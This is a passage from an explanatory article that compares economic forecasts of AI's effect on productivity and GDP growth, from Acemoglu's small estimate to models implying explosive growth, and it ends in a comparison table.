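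Korinek is also a co-author of the innovation-network paper, in which research can produce a singularity within six years. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In the network model, AI has taken over all software research, and software improves itself. The Anthropic scenarios have one stock of ideas for the whole economy and omit important feedback between research and automation. Whatever the inputs, they can't produce the explosive growth possible in the network model or in Aghion and colleagues' earlier models. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their research effect as a likely lower bound.

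The model may underestimate growth because it treats a contract that AI reviews and one that a lawyer reviews as different products, with a σ of 0.5 between them. Each is then as poor a replacement for the other as it would be for a completely different service. Where people care only about the result, output should rise faster than the model predicts, though the assumption may fit clients who insist on a human lawyer. The model may also overestimate growth, because it leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause a recession.

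### Smaller estimates and explosive ones

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known case for a small effect. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, and finds that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. In a reply the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

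Over ten years, that is the difference between a TFP gain of less than 1% and one of about 7%. Economists now treat these as two points in a wider range. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's more recent estimate and close to figures from the OECD. Their substantial scenario is comparable to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and to a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The extreme scenario is far outside this range, mostly because it assumes AI will do much more of the work much sooner.

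Financial firms, consultants and academics have published forecasts in the same range. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects several from 2023. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8, and the McKinsey Global Institute expected 0.1 to 0.6. Even the highest of these would bring total growth to less than 5% a year, about the same as Moll and Imas's baseline.

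Other work has taken explosive growth more seriously. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for it in 2023. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) is another review. Since then, researchers have increasingly used models to estimate dates and growth rates for the possibilities.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one attempt to connect such growth to computing power. It models how advances in chips, algorithms and automation affect the whole economy. Anyone can run it online with different inputs, so it is useful for tracing a disagreement to a particular assumption, but it doesn't have a single growth forecast. Korinek and colleagues use it as a benchmark for their extreme scenario but not for their milder ones.

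The American public's expectations about AI imply more growth than most of the published forecasts did. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They didn't ask for GDP forecasts. Instead, they entered the median answers into their model, which produced a result close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030.

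Responses vary widely around that median. Of the respondents, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will. About 30% expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, and 49% expect it to cut the time at least in half. The survey is useful evidence about expectations, but it is weak evidence about what will happen because most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

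### The models side by side

Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from the share of remaining human work that AI takes over each year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, that share is about 9% a year between mid-2026 and 2030, compared with about 2.4% in their substantial scenario and 0.4% in their modest one. The extreme pace is more than twice the initial pace in Jones and Tonetti's fast future and about five times the pace in their slow one. Predicted growth in 2030 rises almost in step with these rates, even though the two models use different values of σ.

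None of these models combines cheap AI researchers, physical limits on experiments and gradual automation of the rest of the economy, with well-measured inputs for all three. A "yes" in the table's last column therefore means that the model's assumptions imply a century of growth in a decade, and how likely that growth is depends on how likely the assumptions are to hold.

| Model | Human work automated, and how soon | σ | Returns to research (λ/β) | Highest growth | A century of GDP growth in a decade? |
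|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.4% in 2030 | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 9% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 5.4% in 2030 | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 27% by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 15.4% in 2030 | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 1.7% of the remainder a year at first | 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.5% by 2075, 19% in the very long run | No |
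| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers | 4% of the remainder a year at first | 0.3 | 0.33 | Nearly 10% in 2040, infinite before 2060 | Yes, in the 2050s, unless some tasks always need people |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other research, at the start | Bottlenecks added separately | Differs by sector | Infinite within six years | Yes, if output explodes along with technology |
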